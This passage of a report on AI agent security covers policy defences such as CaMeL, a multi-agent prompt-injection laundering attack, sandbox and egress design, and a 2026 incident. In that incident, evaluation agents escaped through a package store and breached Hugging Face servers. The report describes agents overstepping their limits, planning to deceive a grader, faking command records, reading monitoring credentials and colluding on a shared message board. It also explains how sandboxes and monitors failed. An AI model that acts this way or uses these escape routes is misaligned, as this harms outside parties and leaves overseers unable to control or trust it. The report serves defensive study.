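Enforcing policies can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in the banking part of AgentDojo. Their own agent enforced its labels throughout and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the checks. Attacks on their agent still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. A proof that labels propagate correctly doesn't rule this out, because a policy may permit a harmful call.

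CaMeL also runs significantly slower than defences that only adjust the prompt or filter the input, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which compared several defences on AgentDojo.

### When one agent instructs another

The 0.2% of attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents point to a structural weakness, which Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated with three agents, each running CaMeL. The user asked a coordinator agent to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The coordinator directed two other agents, one that could query the applicant database and one that could send Slack messages and email.

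The researchers put a malicious instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator both treated it as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinator then included the summary in the text of its request to the messaging agent. The coordinator was the messaging agent's user, so the messaging agent treated everything from it as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent added an email to its plan and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

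Each agent's own guarantee had held, but the system as a whole had leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that no such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data can guarantee control-flow integrity as a whole, under a mild assumption about what users can ask the agents to do. CaMeL can still stop some attacks in such systems. In another test, where the attack had to take over the database agent, CaMeL stopped it in all five trials.

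Multi-CaMeL fixes the weakness by giving agents two channels, one for the trusted instruction and one for untrusted values with their labels. The messaging agent's planner would receive the instruction to send Julie a summary but never the summary itself. An email assistant that hands its drafts to a separate mail-sending agent would need the same two channels.

### What the guarantees leave out

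A stranger can still mislead the user. In the summary task, his message could make the quarantined model write that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the assistant would report this to Anna as fact. The assistant takes only the actions Anna asked for, but she may then pay the wrong account. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could also cause an empty summary. They could prevent this by requiring trusted contents as well as a trusted recipient, but then the assistant couldn't send any summary of outside mail. AgentDojo counted some attacks that only changed text as successes, and Costa and colleagues removed these from their totals.

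Someone also has to write the policies and supply the labels, such as who may read an email, before a policy engine can apply the rules. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although people may have shared the message more widely. They also suggest that a system might upgrade a document to "trusted" if a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker fooled the classifier, the system would treat his text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their experiments partly because any set they chose would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results.

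These designs fit open-ended work poorly, because the agent often has to learn from untrusted data what to do next. In AgentDojo, this was true of only 5% of the workplace tasks but 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill, and FIDES blocks them on purpose. A request like "Deal with whatever came in this morning" raises the same problem, because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in some of the messages, and the agent can't tell from sender-based labels which instructions are reasonable.

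Planning in advance also limits an agent's ability to correct itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that answers questions from a database. If the agent's model never reads the query results, a malicious database entry can't influence the model, but the model also can't detect that its query failed to answer the question and try another.

These defenses don't protect users from an agent that misunderstands them. If the planning model picks the wrong Anna from the contacts, her address is trusted, and the email can pass every check if she is entitled to read its contents. In one of FIDES's banking tasks, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening the hidden transaction descriptions. AgentDojo counted the task as completed, and the agent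 broke no policy because it had based its guess only on trusted data.

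## Sandboxes, network limits and the Hugging Face intrusion

CaMeL and FIDES can check only the actions that pass through them, and a script that the agent runs can bypass them. A sandbox restricts the script itself by limiting which files, processes and network addresses it can reach, regardless of what the user wanted or who wrote the text the agent has read.

### Containers, virtual machines and egress control

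A container is a group of programs that the operating system's kernel isolates from the rest of the machine. The kernel lets them see only their own files and processes and can cap the memory they use. But every other program on the machine uses the same kernel, so a flaw in it may let a program escape its container.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the physical computer, it still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Docker, best known for its container software, runs coding agents in microVMs, which are virtual machines pared down to start quickly. An agent has full administrator rights inside its microVM, so it can install software, change settings and start its own containers without affecting the rest of the developer's computer.

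Neither mechanism limits network access by itself. AISI's agents never tried to leave their sandbox, yet they deceived people over the internet because the connection was open. Egress control closes it by limiting which outside addresses programs may contact. The strict version blocks everything except a short list. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends this for most company servers. It suggests that companies that find this too difficult instead send every DNS lookup, which turns a site's name into a numerical address, through their own server and have it refuse the names of services that attackers often abuse. This is weaker because it relies on a list of prohibitions, which Saltzer and Schroeder advised against, and because it controls address lookups without controlling the connections themselves.

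A rule's strength also depends on what enforces it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a taxonomy from March 2026 that scores each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A rule that the agent's programs can ignore, such as a setting for sending their traffic through a filter, scores 1. A rule scores 2 if the programs can't get around it from inside but an operator could reconfigure it. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can reverse it once it applies. A product could advertise "network filtering" at any of these levels.

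| Mechanism | What it restricts | What it leaves open | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, processes and memory | Flaws in the shared kernel; anything placed inside | A script can't read the user's other folders |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a separate kernel | Flaws in the hypervisor; anything placed inside or shared with it | The same, even if the script takes over its own kernel |
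| Egress control | Outside addresses | Whatever the permitted services will do | A script can't upload the contract to an unknown site |

### What a sandbox lets through

A completely closed sandbox would be of little use, so operators leave openings. For example, they put data inside, and an agent can misuse any of it. If the email assistant's sandbox holds the user's whole document folder, the stranger's message could get the assistant to send the contract, which it couldn't do if the sandbox held only the morning's mail.

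Credentials can stay outside the sandbox. Docker keeps keys on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. The agent therefore can't read or publish a key, but it can still use the key through the proxy for anything the receiving service allows.

A sandbox's network limits give less protection when data can leave through a permitted service. The email assistant needs the mail server, so the mail server has to be on the list of permitted addresses. The stranger's address doesn't, because the sandbox hands the message to the mail server, which delivers it to anyone. A sandbox that reliably stops a script from uploading the contract will therefore not stop an email with the contract attached, which only a check on the recipients can do.

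Lists of permitted addresses can also allow more than the work requires. Docker warns that its default list includes broad patterns, one of which covers many Google services besides the AI ones.

Software outside the sandbox may also trust what the agent produces. In one of Docker's modes, the agent edits the developer's real project folder, which can contain files that run automatically during ordinary work. Docker tells developers to review changes before running the modified code, and warns that the usual comparison of old and new code leaves out some of these files. The email assistant would pose the same risk if it saved drafts in a folder whose contents the user's mail program sends automatically. The contract could then leave without the assistant using the network. Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that the firm's researchers presented seven sandbox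 escapes in popular coding tools at the 2026 Black Hat security conference, all involving trusted software outside the sandbox.

A shared resource can connect sandboxes that should be separate. Docker lets agents use a common store of instructions and scripts, and warns that sandboxes using it share a trust boundary. Its documentation describes the store's default as read-only in one passage and writable in another, so a careful operator would check the setting. OpenAI's agents got much more use out of a shared store than its operators expected.

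### The package store

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production guardrails, so the July 2026 intrusion mainly tested the enforced boundary. However, the models still had whatever restraint they had learned in training.

Each run had its own container, with a command line, Python and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled the network separately and gave the containers no direct internet connection. But many tasks need extra software, so the containers could contact Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet for them.

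This made Artifactory a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it had access that the agents lacked and acted on their requests. Agents found flaws that let them use it to reach other addresses. The network block around each container was still in place, but it no longer isolated the agents.

Because Artifactory was exempt from that block, it had to meet Anderson's requirements itself, which a commercial package store with many functions is unlikely to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but Anderson's panel warned that testing can't prove that no flaws remain.

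### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task couldn't download the files it needed, so it tried to get them through Artifactory, a package store, and failed. Four days later, an agent in a similar position left a note in Artifactory asking whether others had the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and replied. They didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write to the store.

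By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. At about the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. But in early July, the incident responders still didn't understand the importance of the message board.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

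OpenAI responded more strongly only after the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory on 4 July and an investigation found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the flaw it knew about and rebuilt the service. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, having found a different flaw in the same service.

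Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely accepts this and writes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The July repair also had a technical weakness, because it removed one way of misusing Artifactory but left the containers connected to a complex program with internet access.

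### Seven hundred agents

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine beneath their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, and it got out through Artifactory instead. Over the next four days, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and used them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one part of one server to administrator-level control in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

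The most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these users joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

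Most of the activity started with tasks that the agents could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a way to cheat on any task within four hours. But they believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

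METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to harm a real company without permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. The email assistant makes a similar mistake when it takes a stranger's message for an instruction from the user.

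A few agents refused to take part, but this did little to protect Hugging Face, because one agent could find the credentials and post them for hundreds of others to use.

OpenAI's training had made some of this behaviour more likely. Agents sometimes earned a reward after probing their surroundings for an unintended way to finish a task, and such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. These rewards worked against safety training, which is supposed to teach restraint.

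### Detection after the attack

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code at Hugging Face. It concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's network, where agents were by then breaking into more systems. That day the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

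OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so the test is easier than catching something new. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the responders let the run continue even though they understood much of what was happening.

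### What a hundredfold reduction would mean

In the test OpenAI created after the incident, its production harness and system prompt could reduce a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the two rates behind this ratio, and it identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another.

The hundredfold reduction in OpenAI's evaluation doesn't imply that only about 7 agents would have taken part in the intrusion, instead of about 700 of the 1,200 on the message board. The evaluation measures a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure, whereas METR counted agents that had already found the message board and joined an attack there, often by using access that another agent had obtained. The agents also influenced one another, so the number taking part need not fall in proportion to each one's propensity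 to attack.

The result could be better than 7. With few willing agents, the message board might never have grown, and nobody might have found a way into Hugging Face. It could also be much worse, because one successful agent can open the way for the rest. Imagine 20,000 agents running separately, each with some chance of finding a way out and posting it:

| Chance per agent before the cut | Expected number after a hundredfold cut | Chance that at least one succeeds |
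|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 86% |

In both rows, a breakout was practically certain before the cut. Without the starting rate, nobody can tell whether the production guardrails would have made the intrusion unlikely or only delayed its start slightly.

OpenAI also found in a retrospective analysis that its reviewer, auto-review, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in recorded runs. But auto-review examines tool calls that require elevated permissions, and agents could post on the message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages. It might therefore never have examined the messages that brought the agents together.

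All of these results are preliminary. OpenAI produced them after it knew what the agents had done, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. METR says the cyber classifiers, which were off, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This is an informed outside opinion, but METR did not test it.

### When layers multiply

A guardrail that sometimes fails can still be valuable in front of a sandbox that sometimes fails. The chance that both fail is

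P(both fail) = P(guardrail fails) × P(sandbox fails, given that the guardrail has failed)

If the failures are independent, the second term is the sandbox's ordinary failure rate, and the two rates multiply. Two layers that each fail 2% of the time would then both fail in 0.04% of cases. But suppose half of each layer's failures have a common cause, which occurs 1% of the time and defeats both layers at once.

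| Number of layers, each failing 2% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 1.01% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 1.00% |

With the shared weakness, a second layer halves the risk and a third barely reduces it further. An operator who multiplied the published failure rates of three products would think the system was more than a thousand times safer than it was.

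On 9 July, the network controls still worked after an agent had taken over the virtual machine, so those two layers were independent to that extent. But Artifactory was reachable from inside and offered a way past both. It also carried the agents' messages. The agents later read secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so the containment failure put detection at risk too.

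A sandbox with a software flaw holds until someone finds the flaw, and then fails for everyone who knows about it, rather than failing by chance each time as the formula might suggest. Knowledge of the flaw spread on the message board within hours. An agent that has already ignored its instructions is also more likely than average to look for a way out, which raises the second term in the formula.

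Guardrails can also share weaknesses with the sandbox. A model that reviews commands is of limited use if the agent controls the software that runs them. METR found that some agents broke out of their container and learned to make it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained such false records. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the steps needed to set up the deception remained visible. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

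A reviewing model may also be too similar to the agent. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to help analyse the large volume of text, with roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not explicitly call the agent's behaviour malicious. METR saw no evidence that Sol did this deliberately, but acknowledges that it might not have detected lying. A company that uses one model to check another of the same family can't assume that their errors are independent.

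### Neglected basics or more capable agents

Several security practitioners think the incident mainly shows that OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, describes "a sandbox with a hole, and a system that appears to have been unmonitored". Jen Waltz, who runs a security consultancy, says the sandbox worked as designed but the environment around it failed. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute distinguishes more generally between guardrails, which he calls "etiquette", and access control, which he calls "law".

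The head of the software vendor Coder, who wrote the TechRadar article, similarly argues that poorly built sandboxes are easy to escape and that a properly configured one would have led to a very different outcome.

Much of the evidence supports them. Many containers shared one credential, the package store had more internet access than it needed, and responders let a run continue after a serious alert. When agents took over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel.

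But two of the descriptions go too far. Agents took control of the virtual machine beneath the sandbox, so the sandbox did not simply work as designed. The system also had some monitoring. OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but the response failed, and OpenAI had not extended other monitors to these tests.

The agents also found previously unknown flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, reports that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI staff with eight newly listed vulnerabilities in Artifactory. A company can't patch a flaw that nobody has found, but it can limit what an attacker gains. Willison concludes that the best models, without additional guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. If he is right, an operator who relies on a sandbox alone is assuming that it has no flaw the agents can reach.

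Others put more weight on the agents' behaviour. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. METR's findings partly support this view, because the agents understood that they were out of bounds and spent days looking for ways around the limits. An employee with the same access would usually have stopped. But METR studied only one week of activity, which OpenAI chose, and did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

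OpenAI concluded that no organisation should assume any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls for each of prevention, detection and limiting the damage. This conclusion fits the incident better than blaming the sandbox or the models alone. If the models had been more restrained, most agents might not have looked for a way out, and a narrower package service would have left the rest with fewer ways out to find.

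### What OpenAI rebuilt

In July, OpenAI repaired Artifactory, then removed it from the research containers after the second escape. It also required those containers to run inside microVMs and at first denied them all outbound access. Removing Artifactory and blocking outbound access deal with the cause more directly than the repair did, because an agent has to reach a service to exploit it.

The permanent design, which OpenAI set out on 26 August 2026, has two separate layers of network isolation, one for the sandbox and one for the group of machines that hosts it. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, and building tools that use its own models to test the boundaries continually. Continual testing matters because an unrelated change to the system may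 break a boundary that works today.

High-risk tasks are not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cache of web content that some of them need. Because the cache is a permitted service, OpenAI will have to guard it as closely as it should have guarded Artifactory. In May, agents used an earlier version of the cache to write to Hugging Face with exposed credentials and set up a relay there. OpenAI has found no connection between that activity and the July attack.

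The email assistant would need the same kind of fix. A general mail server will deliver any message to any address, so the assistant's operator could replace it with a gateway that accepts messages only for approved recipients. The sandbox would let the assistant contact only that gateway. Even a script that bypassed the assistant's mail tool could then send messages only to those recipients.

OpenAI is changing the guardrails too. It is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI is the source for this account, and some of the changes were still unfinished on 26 August.

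The company now also expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a similar rule had applied to network alerts, the run that triggered the 27 June alert should have stopped, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real.
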